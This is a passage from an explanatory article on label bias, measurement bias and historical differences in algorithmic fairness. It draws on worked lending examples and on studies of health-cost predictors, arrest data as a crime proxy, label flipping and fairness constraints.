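Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of high-risk patients. It also made the predictor worse at finding expensive patients, so the choice of label depends partly on what the programme is for. Cost was the standard target throughout the industry, and the manufacturer could argue that care management exists to save money. Even for that purpose, avoidable cost is probably a better label than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on things like primary care.

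Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment and corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each level of risk.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company agreed to keep working on a version for general use. Soon after publication, New York's insurance and health regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the algorithm, to investigate it in a letter to the company. The researchers released their code and a synthetic version of the data, which others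 have since reanalysed.

### Arrests and offences

Measuring the outcome is harder for courts than for hospitals, because no equivalent of a blood test can show whether someone has committed a crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that studies of risk score accuracy often count a person as having reoffended if the police rearrest them or a court convicts them again. They put more trust in outcomes such as failing to appear in court, which depend less on the police.

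There is a strong case against using drug arrests as the outcome label. A drug sale has no victim to call the police, so an arrest usually depends on officers looking for drug sales. Unequal policing therefore distorts drug arrests as a label, just as it does when they are used as a feature. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a predictor trained on this label can overstate the risk that minority defendants will reoffend.

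Records of this kind can also affect the policing that produces later records. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal drug dealing, and each of a police force's 100 patrols records two offences a year. If 60 patrols start in the first neighbourhood and 40 in the second, the police will record 120 offences in the first and 80 in the second. A chief who assigns next year's patrols in proportion to recorded crime will repeat the 60–40 split indefinitely, and the records will seem to justify it. If the chief instead sends most of the patrols to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded crime, the gap will widen.

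Many researchers therefore prefer to predict arrests for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a 2016 paper by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp to support the view that these arrests are less distorted. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the evidence usually given for this view. The racial mix of people arrested for violent crime roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys. Several studies of violent crimes known to the police found that Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested. Officers also have less freedom to ignore a serious assault than a small drug sale.

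Fogliato and colleagues then tested the assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of these incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
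| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, police arrest white offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders, the reverse of the gap that critics of drug arrests describe. Much of this gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of the people recorded as committing simple assaults were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In the Nashville area, 57% were Black, and police made an arrest in 54% of cases. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the data from both areas produces a 15-point gap. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may be less willing to help the police, but they can't tell from their data which explanation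 is right.

The lower arrest rates also don't show that police favour Black offenders. Lantz and Wenger, whom Fogliato and colleagues cite, also found fewer arrests overall when the offender was Black. But when they looked only at crimes that Black and white people had committed together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Comparing people involved in the same incident removes many differences between cases, such as the city and the quality of the evidence. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, their own estimate of the effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they included.

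Their study doesn't refute the narrower claim that violent arrests are less distorted than drug arrests, which may well be true, but it does undermine treating violent arrests as an unbiased record of violence. A score trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. It would probably also make people likely to commit rape look safer than people likely to commit aggravated assault, only because rape leads to an arrest much less often. Adjusting the labels on the assumption that police always over-arrest Black people could make the errors for robbery worse.

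The study has important limits. It covers only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations. Some agencies may not submit incidents that end without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. Police probably arrested the wrong person in some cases. Most Hispanic people are also classed as white in the data.

### Two lenders with the same file

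Cases 2 and 3 show why a lender can't settle this kind of question by studying its own records more closely. Suppose the lender's file has columns for group, income and whether the borrower defaulted. The group and income columns are accurate, but the file doesn't include savings, which explain the real difference in case 3. Half of each group has a higher income and half has a lower one.

| Borrowers | Recorded defaults, both cases | Actual defaults, case 2 | Actual defaults, case 3 |
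|---|---|---|---|
| A, higher income (500) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A, lower income (500) | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| B, higher income (500) | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| B, lower income (500) | 220 | 180 | 220 |

In case 2, the lender has wrongly recorded a default for 12.5% of B's repayers at each income level (60 of the 480 with higher incomes and 40 of the 320 with lower incomes). In case 3 it has made no mistakes, but its file is identical to the one in case 2.

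A predictor that uses income and group will therefore learn the same scores in both cases, including a 16% risk of default for B's higher earners. If the lender tests the predictor on held-back records, about 16% of these borrowers will have a recorded default, so the score will look accurate. Their true risk is 16% in case 3 but only 4% in case 2. With the earlier cutoff of one in seven, the lender will refuse them in both cases. This is the profitable decision in case 3, but in case 2 the lender turns away 500 people who are exactly as safe as the higher earners in A, all of whom it approves.

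Any calculation the lender runs on the file, whether it measures accuracy, calibration or error rates, must give the same answer for both cases because it starts from the same numbers. No such calculation can therefore distinguish the case with label bias from the case without it, and collecting more records in the same way wouldn't help. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, make the general point that many different causal stories can produce the same dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge.

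The two cases would be easier to tell apart if the file also included the date and amount of every payment, because the false defaults would then conflict with the payment history. But those payment records would be new evidence about the true outcome.

### Evidence from outside the file

This lender could find out the truth quite cheaply. It has 300 recorded defaults in B, and in case 2 a third of them are false. It could choose 30 at random and compare them with bank statements. In case 2 about ten of the 30 borrowers would turn out to have repaid, and the chance of finding none at all would be less than one in 100,000. In case 3 there would be none to find. (A full audit would also check some of the recorded repayments, in case the lender had missed real defaults.)

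Researchers can measure crime by surveying victims or offenders. Victim surveys include incidents that nobody reported to the police, but they can't cover murder, and they miss drug sales, which have no direct victim. Surveys that ask people about their own offending can cover both reported and unreported crimes, if people answer honestly. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these surveys have sampled young people in particular places, as one project did in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. The results may not apply to a 40-year-old defendant in another state.

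In medicine, researchers can sometimes measure label errors directly. An American health survey asks people whether they have received a diagnosis of diabetes and also measures their blood sugar. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses this survey to compare diagnoses with actual disease. It cites an estimate that 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 100 people out of 1,000 in each group had diabetes, doctors would have diagnosed 84 of the insured diabetics and 71 of the uninsured. A predictor trained on diagnoses would then rate uninsured people as less likely to have diabetes, and a clinic that relied on it would offer them fewer tests, even though doctors miss their diabetes more often.

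Mikhaeil and colleagues correct for this with a measurement model, a statistical model of how the true outcome turns into the label. They assume that each person has an unobserved severity of diabetes, which depends on the person's features. In the model, a person has the disease if their severity is above one threshold, but a doctor diagnoses it only above a higher threshold, which is higher still for people without insurance. Fitting the model to the diagnoses gives an estimate of each person's risk of having the disease, diagnosed or not.

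The model assumes that nobody has a false diagnosis and that insurance affects diagnosis in this way. It also requires the distance between the thresholds as an input, because the diagnoses alone aren't enough to estimate it. A low rate of diagnosis among uninsured people could mean that few of them have diabetes and doctors find most cases, or that many have it and doctors miss a large share. Mikhaeil and colleagues set the thresholds using published estimates of undiagnosed diabetes. When they checked the results against the blood tests, their model was well calibrated for people with and without insurance, and it predicted diabetes better than ordinary models trained on the diagnoses.

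Mikhaeil and colleagues also tested their measurement model on simulated data about crime and arrests. It did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes when its assumptions were right, but a wrong assumption about how offending varied between neighbourhoods made its errors systematically worse in some neighbourhoods than in others. Nobody can check that assumption for real crime the way a blood test can check a diagnosis. They argue that a measurement model is still worthwhile because its assumptions are visible, whereas people who train directly on arrests also assume something about how arrests relate to crime, usually without stating it.

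A visible assumption can also be varied to see whether it changes the decision. Suppose that the lender misses no real defaults but wrongly records a default for a share m of B's repayers, at random. If the recorded default rate for some set of borrowers in B is r, their true rate is

(r − m) / (1 − m).

For B's higher earners, r is 16%. The true rate is 16% if m is zero, as in case 3, and 4% if m is 12.5%, as in case 2. It falls below the cutoff of one in seven if m is above 2%. To decide on these applicants, the lender therefore only needs to check enough files to tell whether its clerks' error rate is above 2%, without estimating the rate precisely.

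## Why correcting one error can worsen the other

Giving the model each borrower's group corrected the scores in case 1. It makes them worse in case 2, where the labels are wrong, and exactly right in case 3, where the difference is real.

In the simplest version, the data contain no features other than group. A group-blind model then predicts a 75% chance of repayment for all 2,000 borrowers, because 1,500 of them have a recorded repayment. A group-aware model predicts 80% for group A and 70% for group B.

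| Group | Group-blind score | Group-aware score | True rate, case 2 | True rate, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 80% | 70% |

A common way to compare models is to square the difference between each score and the true rate, then average over all borrowers. The group-blind model is off by five points for everyone, so its average squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 in both cases. The group-aware model has no error in case 3. In case 2 it is right about A and ten points too low for B, which gives an average of 0.005, twice that of the group-blind model. If the lender uses the group-aware model and approves anyone with at least a 72% chance of repaying, it turns away all 1,000 people in B, which is a mistake in case 2.

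### Both errors in one file

A lender's records can have bad features and bad labels at once. Suppose the slow branch from case 1 has put false late-payment marks on 200 borrowers in B, and a clerk has also falsely recorded defaults for a random 12.5% of B's repayers. The table compares borrowers' true repayment rates with the scores each model would give them.

| Borrowers | Actual rate | Group-blind score | Group-aware score |
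|---|---|---|---|
| A, marked (200) | 40% | 51% | 40% |
| B, marked (400) | 65% | 51% | 57% |
| A, unmarked (800) | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| B, unmarked (600) | 90% | 85% | 79% |

Using group membership brings the scores of B's marked borrowers closer to their actual rate, because it partly offsets the false marks. But it also lets the clerk's false defaults count against B alone, and the score of B's unmarked borrowers drops from 85% to 79%. With a cutoff of 80%, the group-blind lender approves all 600 of these unmarked borrowers and the group-aware lender refuses them all. The group-aware model still has the lower average squared error (0.0051 against 0.0067), so a lender who looked only at overall accuracy would prefer it.

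Baumann (2025) simulates the two errors separately in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. In one simulation, a college uses test scores that understate one group's skills. A model that uses group membership can adjust for this with only a slight loss of accuracy, while a group-blind model loses more accuracy and has unequal results on every fairness measure tested. In another, a bank's records understate how creditworthy women are. Here only the group-blind model avoids the error, because none of its other features reveal who is a woman, which is rarely true of real lenders' data.

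### When to leave a feature out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding a feature can make a model worse when the label is biased, and they give a condition under which a developer should leave a feature out. Developers often assume otherwise, because they expect the training algorithm to ignore a useless feature.

As before, Y* is the true outcome. Write X for the features already in the model and Z for the one in question. The simpler model's score is r(X), the average label among people with features X. The fuller model's score is r(X, Z), which also takes account of Z. The theorem says that if

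Cov( r(X, Z), Y* | X ) ≤ 0,

then r(X) predicts the true outcome at least as well as r(X, Z), measured by average squared error. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The condition therefore means that, among people who are alike on X, those who get a higher score from the fuller model are no more likely to have the true outcome.

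The proof shows that adding Z changes the average squared error by V − 2C, where V is the average variance of the fuller model's scores among people with the same X, and C is the average covariance in the condition above. Giving people with the same X different scores adds V to the error. Adding Z therefore reduces the error only if those differences follow the truth closely enough that C is more than half of V.

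In cases 2 and 3, Z is the group and X is empty. The scores of 80% and 70% have a variance of 0.0025 in both cases. In case 2, the group is unrelated to true repayment, so C is zero and the error rises by 0.0025. In case 3, C is also 0.0025 and the error falls by that amount. Between these extremes, the group column reduces this lender's error if more than half of the recorded ten-point gap is real, which is the case when fewer than one in six of B's 300 recorded defaults are false.

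Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give a rule that is easier to apply. A developer should drop a feature if, given the other features, its relation to the label has the opposite sign from its relation to the true outcome. This rule assumes that the score is linear in the feature, as in a weighted sum. Case 2 does not quite fit the rule, because the group's relation to true repayment is zero rather than positive, but the general theorem covers it.

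A developer can calculate the feature's relation to the label from the records, but usually has to assume its relation to the true outcome or estimate it from a small sample in which someone has measured that outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that such a sample can help in choosing features even when it is too small to train a model on. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice is right and extra features do no harm.

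### Neighbourhoods and arrests

The two errors can easily have opposite signs in policing. Suppose police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a tenth in another, and one person from each has five past arrests. The first person has probably committed about ten offences and the second about fifty. If past behaviour continues, the person from the heavily policed neighbourhood is less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested.

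Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulate this, with arrests that depend on both behaviour and neighbourhood. They train one model to predict later arrests from earlier arrests, and a second that also uses neighbourhood. The second model always predicts arrests better, but it predicts behaviour worse when neighbourhood has little or no effect on behaviour.

Their equations show how much the two relations can differ. All the quantities are standardised to a variance of 1, and policing, past behaviour and the persistence of behaviour each have an effect of 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then among people with the same arrest record, neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.31 with later arrests and −0.064 with later behaviour. The covariance with later behaviour turns positive once neighbourhood's effect on behaviour exceeds about 0.09. But the same equations imply that the simpler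 model performs better until that effect reaches about 0.38, because until then C is less than half of V. A developer who dropped features only when the two covariances had opposite signs would therefore keep some harmful ones.

The researchers then studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They used real rearrest records but simulated the offending, since nobody recorded it. Their simpler model used age and the number of past arrests, and the fuller one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They simulated later offending under a range of assumptions about the effect of the area. The simpler model ranked people better when those arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. The fuller model did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to offend.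 The choice of model therefore depends on the assumption, and the study can't show which assumption is true of the county.

### Medical need without past costs

Medicine allows a better test because researchers can observe something closer to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalyzed the data of Obermeyer and colleagues, who had found that a score trained on medical costs understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer's team had replaced the label, while Zanger-Tishler's team kept cost as the label and changed the features.

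The fuller model had 150 predictors, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The simpler one had only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the number of places in the care programme, the simpler model enrolled more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients. (The comparison used the synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released.)

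Because the simpler model leaves out 22 predictors at once, the comparison doesn't show the effect of any one of them. Past costs are probably the most important, since they help predict who will spend a lot next year, including people who spend more than others with the same illnesses. The result doesn't justify removing race from medical models in general. In the cancer study by Zink and colleagues, adding race gave better-calibrated predictions, but the label in that study was recorded cancer rather than spending.

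### Flipping labels on purpose

In real data, nobody usually knows how many labels are wrong. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues therefore added a known amount of label error themselves. They ran eight tests on seven datasets, using one dataset twice with different groups. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's labels from positive to negative, for example from high income to low income. They left the labels in the test data unchanged and treated them as correct.

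They then measured the gap in true positive rates, the difference between groups in the share of positive cases that the model recognises. In the Adult dataset, from the 1994 American census, the positive cases are people who earn more than $50,000. A gap of 0.08 means that the share of high earners the model recognised was eight percentage points higher among men than among women. In a separate experiment, they left all the labels correct but removed the disadvantaged group from the training data. The table gives the average gap over ten runs. Its last column shows how well the features reveal group membership (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

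| Dataset and grouping | No change | 20% of labels flipped | All flipped | Group removed | Features reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Crime in US communities, by race | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| US employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
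| German credit, by age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

In the Adult dataset, with groups defined by gender, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as training on no women. Flipping 20% of the labels widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in four of the eight tests. Removing the group made little difference in most tests, and it narrowed the gap in Adult by marital status. The gap barely changed in COMPAS in either experiment.

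None of these models had the group as an input, so the false labels could affect one group more than the other only through features that reveal membership. If those features reveal it clearly, the model can learn a lower rate for the disadvantaged group, much as the group-aware lender learns 70% for B. With less revealing features, the model can't separate the groups well, and the error spreads across both. In the COMPAS, employment and German credit data, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell too, which kept the gap small. The four tests with the most revealing features ended with the four widest gaps.

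A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model is free of label bias. A lender that drops every feature related to group membership may narrow the gap by refusing more good applicants in both groups.

The researchers also tested whether leaving a group out was better than training on bad labels for it. With 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight tests. Most of these differences were well within the variation between runs, and only the one for Adult by marital status was clearly larger. The finding is a good reason to doubt that more data on a group always helps it, but a weak reason to exclude the group. The test labels may also contain errors. The COMPAS label, for instance, is based on rearrest, so the experiment measures the effect of adding errors to a label that was already doubtful.

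### Fairness constraints on faulty records

A lender can require its decisions to meet a fairness constraint, such as approving the same share of each group, instead of changing the features. It has to check the constraint against its own records, which may be wrong. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) works out when a constraint that holds on faulty records also holds for the actual applicants. In the paper's model, a firm sees one score per applicant and sets a cutoff for each group.

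| Error in the records | Equal approval rates | Equal approval of would-be repayers | Equal approval of would-be defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of B's repayers recorded as defaulters | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Some of A's defaulters recorded as repayers | Holds | Generally fails | Holds |
| B's features understated | Generally fails | Holds only if repayers' features are accurate | Holds only if defaulters' features are accurate |

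Neither kind of label error affects whether approval rates are equal (statistical parity), because counting approvals doesn't require labels. Readers can check the other results in the first row on case 2, where the lender has mislabelled 100 of B's 800 repayers at random. The 700 correctly labelled repayers have about the same mix of scores as all 800, so if the lender approves 75% of the recorded repayers, it approves about 75% of the real ones.

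B's 300 recorded defaulters, by contrast, include those 100 repayers. Suppose the lender really approves 20% of would-be defaulters in both groups, and 75% of B's would-be repayers. It would then approve 40 real defaulters and 75 mislabelled repayers, who together make up 38% of B's recorded defaulters. To bring that figure down to A's 20%, the lender would raise B's cutoff and turn away more people who would have repaid.

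A constraint can still be met when the labels are wrong, but meeting it doesn't correct the error. Liao and Naghizadeh show that mislabelling B's repayers raises the cutoff for B, and that under any of these constraints it also raises the cutoff for A, because the constraint links the two cutoffs. When few people in B qualify, the cutoff for B is more sensitive to small label errors under equal approval rates than under equal approval of would-be repayers. In a simulation of feature errors, the order was reversed. The constraints did prevent a worse result in an experiment with American credit scores. As the researchers lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers, an unconstrained firm soon stopped lending to them, while every constrained firm continued.

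In Baumann's simulated bank, however, equal approval of would-be repayers failed. The results seem to differ because the two studies mislabel different people. Liao and Naghizadeh assume that repayers with high and low scores are equally likely to be mislabelled. Baumann lowers every woman's recorded creditworthiness by roughly the same amount, so the women who lose their "repaid" label are those who were only just above the cutoff. The women who keep it are stronger than average, so the bank's records overstate the share of creditworthy women it approves.

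Under this uniform shift, however, statistical parity repaired the bias completely. The records still put women in roughly the right order, so a lower cutoff for women cancelled the error. Baumann warns that this depends on the shift being the same for all women. If clerks were strict only with women in certain jobs or branches, no single cutoff for women could restore the correct order. When he simulated a real group difference instead of a recording error, statistical parity reduced accuracy, and larger differences led to larger reductions.

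### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Fairness constraints can make predictions of true outcomes more or less accurate, but they can't improve on the best rule for the recorded labels. For example, a lender that has already found the most profitable rule on its records can't find a better one for those records by ruling some options out. Critics of fairness constraints say that they make predictions less accurate, and that in criminal justice this means releasing more people who will commit crimes. The argument from the lender's records supports this claim only when accuracy is measured against recorded labels.

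Cases 2 and 3 share the same file, which shows default rates of 4% for A's higher earners, 16% for B's higher earners, and over a third for lower earners in both groups. Suppose again that a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns, and count the profit on one repaid loan as 1. Without a constraint, the lender approves only A's 500 higher earners. To equalise approval rates, it also approves B's 500 higher earners. According to the file, 420 of them will repay and 80 will default, for a loss of 60. That is what happens in case 3. In case 2, 480 repay and only 20 default, so the lender gains 360. The lender estimates the cost of fairness at 60 in both cases, although in case 2 equalising approval rates raises its profit.

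Several studies have found gains of this kind. Liao and Naghizadeh credit Blum and Stangl with showing that, when records mislabel qualified members of a disadvantaged group, requiring equal true positive rates can improve accuracy. Wick and colleagues, whom they also cite, studied the trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity when label errors favoured one group and harmed the other. When Liao and Naghizadeh flipped training labels in the Adult and German credit data, constrained models were sometimes more accurate than unconstrained ones. They suggest that the constraint keeps the model from fitting the false labels too closely. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct labels because they had introduced the errors themselves.

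Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make this argument for a real system. They trained models on the COMPAS data and compared the most accurate model with one that classified almost equal shares of each group as low risk. Equalising the shares reduced accuracy by 30.93% for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else. They argue that this loss matters little, because COMPAS predicts arrests, which are a racially biased record of crime. They cite figures for drug offences in which Black people are 29% of those arrested but an estimated 12.5% of users. They reason that if equalising the shares corrects for this bias, predictions of actual reoffending should be no less accurate than before.

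They are right that lost accuracy on a biased outcome is a poor measure of social cost. But they don't measure accuracy on reoffending, so the second half of the argument remains a conjecture. They define the outcome by the COMPAS score itself, counting six to ten as high risk, so the losses in accuracy mostly show how far the constrained model departs from COMPAS, rather than how well it predicts crime. A follow-up comparison covers what 6,216 people did over two years, but it again relies on arrest records.

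A similar problem affects an earlier study of American mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which the article cites in support. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494, and accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15 percentage points. The label was whether a lender had approved the application, so an "error" could mean approving someone a past lender had refused, and nobody knows whether that person would have repaid.

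A constraint can raise true accuracy only if the label error disadvantages the group that the constraint helps. This is plausible for drug arrests but much less clear for robbery and assault, where Fogliato and colleagues found that police made arrests in a smaller share of recorded incidents with Black offenders.

The error also has to be large enough for the constraint to help. In the lending example, equal approval rates help only when the error rate is above 2%, the point at which B's higher earners become safe enough to approve. Even when a label is biased against a group, the constraint can overcorrect, because part of the recorded gap is real. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not consider this possibility in their reasoning.

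Finally, the records have to put people within each group in roughly the right order of risk. If the clerk had recorded false defaults for 200 of B's higher earners and none of its lower earners, the file would show a default rate of 44% for B's higher earners and 36% for its lower earners. A lender that wanted to match its 500 loans in A with 500 in B would choose the lower earners and lose money on them, even though B's higher earners are as safe as A's.

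A developer may be able to make predictions fairer with little or no loss of accuracy, even when accuracy is measured against the recorded labels. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Black and colleagues on "model multiplicity", the finding that a prediction problem almost always has many models with about the same accuracy. Some of these models treat groups more equally than others, and a developer who compares them may find a fairer one. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about label bias, but it doesn't guarantee full parity either. Among the COMPAS models that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared, smaller differences between groups generally went with lower accuracy.

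A lender that knows the size and pattern of its label errors doesn't need parity to make its predictions more accurate, because it can correct the scores directly, as in case 2. Parity is most useful for improving accuracy when a lender has good outside evidence that the groups repay equally often but doesn't know how its records went wrong. The moral case for parity doesn't depend on the labels being wrong.

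## Accurate records of unequal conditions

In case 3, the lender could check every file against bank statements and find nothing to correct. B's higher default rate is a historical difference, which means in symbols that

P(Y* = 1 | A = a) ≠ P(Y* = 1 | A = b),

even though the label Y matches the true outcome Y* for every borrower. The formula leaves out the cause of the gap, which the lender can't find in its file either. Features can have historical differences too, as B's smaller savings do.

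### Adding savings to the file

Suppose the lender now collects accurate information on savings, which its file lacked. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table ignores income and groups borrowers by whether they have savings.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with savings | 750 | 75 | 10% |
| A, without savings | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| B, with savings | 500 | 50 | 10% |
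| B, without savings | 500 | 250 | 50% |

Savings explain the whole gap, since people with the same savings default equally often in both groups. A model that uses savings doesn't need the group column, and its scores are calibrated. But it still predicts an average default rate of 20% for A and 30% for B. With the cutoff of one in seven, the lender approves 75% of A and 50% of B.

The savings column does help people in B. A lender that knew only the borrowers' groups would refuse everyone, because both groups' default rates, 20% and 30%, are above the cutoff. With the column, it lends to 500 people in B, and 450 of them repay.

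Better measurement can also widen the predicted gap. Suppose the lender had put a random fifth of the borrowers in the wrong savings category. A model trained on those records without the group column would predict average default rates of about 23% for A and 27% for B, because each recorded category would mix people with and without savings. Correcting the records would widen the predicted gap to ten points.

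### Where the gap enters

In an early classification from 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems by its origin, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the way people use a system. An accurate record of B's smaller savings would count as pre-existing bias, but so would a false reference in which a prejudiced employer calls a reliable woman unreliable. We therefore can't tell whether records are accurate just from knowing that a gap has social origins.

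Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it is, which can come from measurement error or an unrepresentative sample. For example, immigrant communities have often relied on informal lending, so a credit file that counts only bank loans can miss many of the debts their members repaid. Data have societal bias when they record objectionable social structures, even when they are accurate and representative. In the paper's example, a perfect measure of crime would have no statistical bias, but the crime rates would still reflect the society that produced them, including its decisions about what to make a crime.

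*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision more formally, using three "spaces". Each space is a set of people or outcomes with a measure of how far apart any two members are. The construct space contains the qualities that the decision-maker would ideally use, the observed space contains the available measurements, and the decision space contains the results. For example, a college might care about grit, or perseverance towards a goal. It can't observe grit directly, so it gives applicants a questionnaire and uses the scores to decide whom to admit.

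Friedler and colleagues use "structural bias" to mean that measurement distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. The name is confusing because it suggests an unjust social structure but refers to a fault in measurement. They call the same kind of distortion between the observed space and the decision space "direct discrimination". Neither term covers case 3, because the people in B really have less money to fall back on, so the gap already exists in the construct space.

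Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, therefore add a fourth space for innate potential, based on John Rawls's distinction between native endowments and the abilities people later develop. They use "life's bias" to mean whatever leads people with the same potential to develop different abilities. In their example, two groups have the same potential to become good salespeople, but one has less money, so its members more often take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. By the time a company is hiring, members of the poorer group are worse at selling on average, and their CVs correctly reflect this.

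Life's bias may or may not be unjust, depending on the theory of justice applied. This distinguishes it from societal bias, which Hertweck and colleagues read as a departure from the world as it should and could be. Suppose a health service spends more on detecting an inherited disease in the population where it is most common. The extra spending is a form of life's bias because it affects how each population's potential turns into actual health, but if it is fair, it isn't societal bias.

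The table compares the terms by the step at which the gap enters.

| Source | Before measurement | During measurement | During the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing bias | Pre-existing bias if the cause is prejudice, technical bias if it is equipment | Technical bias, or emergent bias once people use the system |
| Friedler and colleagues | No separate term | Structural bias | Direct discrimination |
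| Mitchell and colleagues | Societal bias | Statistical bias | No separate term |
| Hertweck and colleagues | Life's bias | Measurement bias | Direct discrimination |
| The lending cases | Historical difference (case 3) | Measurement bias (case 1), label bias (case 2) | None |

Innate potential is the hardest of the four spaces to define and measure. Hertweck and colleagues place it at conception rather than birth, because social influences begin in the womb. They also quote Rawls's view that potential can't develop without social conditions, so it is doubtful that anyone could measure it separately from those conditions. Innate potential also fits loans less well than jobs, because having savings isn't an innate talent. In case 3, it makes more sense to ask what savings people would have had without the past discrimination.

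### Two assumptions about the records

A decision-maker usually can't observe the construct space, so it must make assumptions about that space. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely match the qualities that matter, and the second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in those qualities.

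*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives simpler, exact versions of the two assumptions for the outcome. "What you see is what you get" means that Y = Y* for everyone. "We're all equal" means that Y* is independent of A, so both groups have the same true default rate. If both assumptions held, the recorded default rates would also be equal, so a lender whose records show a gap must reject at least one. The lender can't tell which from the file, because the file is the same in case 2, where the first assumption is false, and in case 3, where the second is false.

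Both assumptions can also be false. If 40 of B's 300 recorded defaults were false, its true default rate would be 26%, below the recorded 30% but above A's 20%. Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. They propose a family of intermediate worldviews, with a parameter for how biased the records are against a group. For this lender, the parameter could be the share of the recorded ten-point gap that comes from error. That share is 100% in case 2, 40% in the example above and zero in case 3.

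"We're all equal" is also ambiguous. Friedler and colleagues define it as equality in the qualities that matter for the decision. They also allow a second reading, in which the groups do differ but the decision-maker should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school. They use one axiom for both readings because, they say, the mathematics is the same.

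Hertweck and colleagues object that this merges two separate claims, one about equal potential and one about equal present ability. Both could be true in case 2, but in case 3 only the claim about potential could be true. The difference matters to the lender because approving equal shares of both groups raised its profit in case 2 but lowered it in case 3. The lender could use bank statements to refute the claim that the groups repay equally often, but not to test the claim that they had equal potential.

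### Causal graphs for the three lenders

Adriaensen and colleagues draw the differences between these faults as causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Applied to the lending cases, their graphs look like this:

| Fault | Causes and effects |
|---|---|
| Measurement bias (case 1) | group → recorded finances ← actual finances → repayment |
| Label bias (case 2) | actual finances → repayment → recorded repayment ← group |
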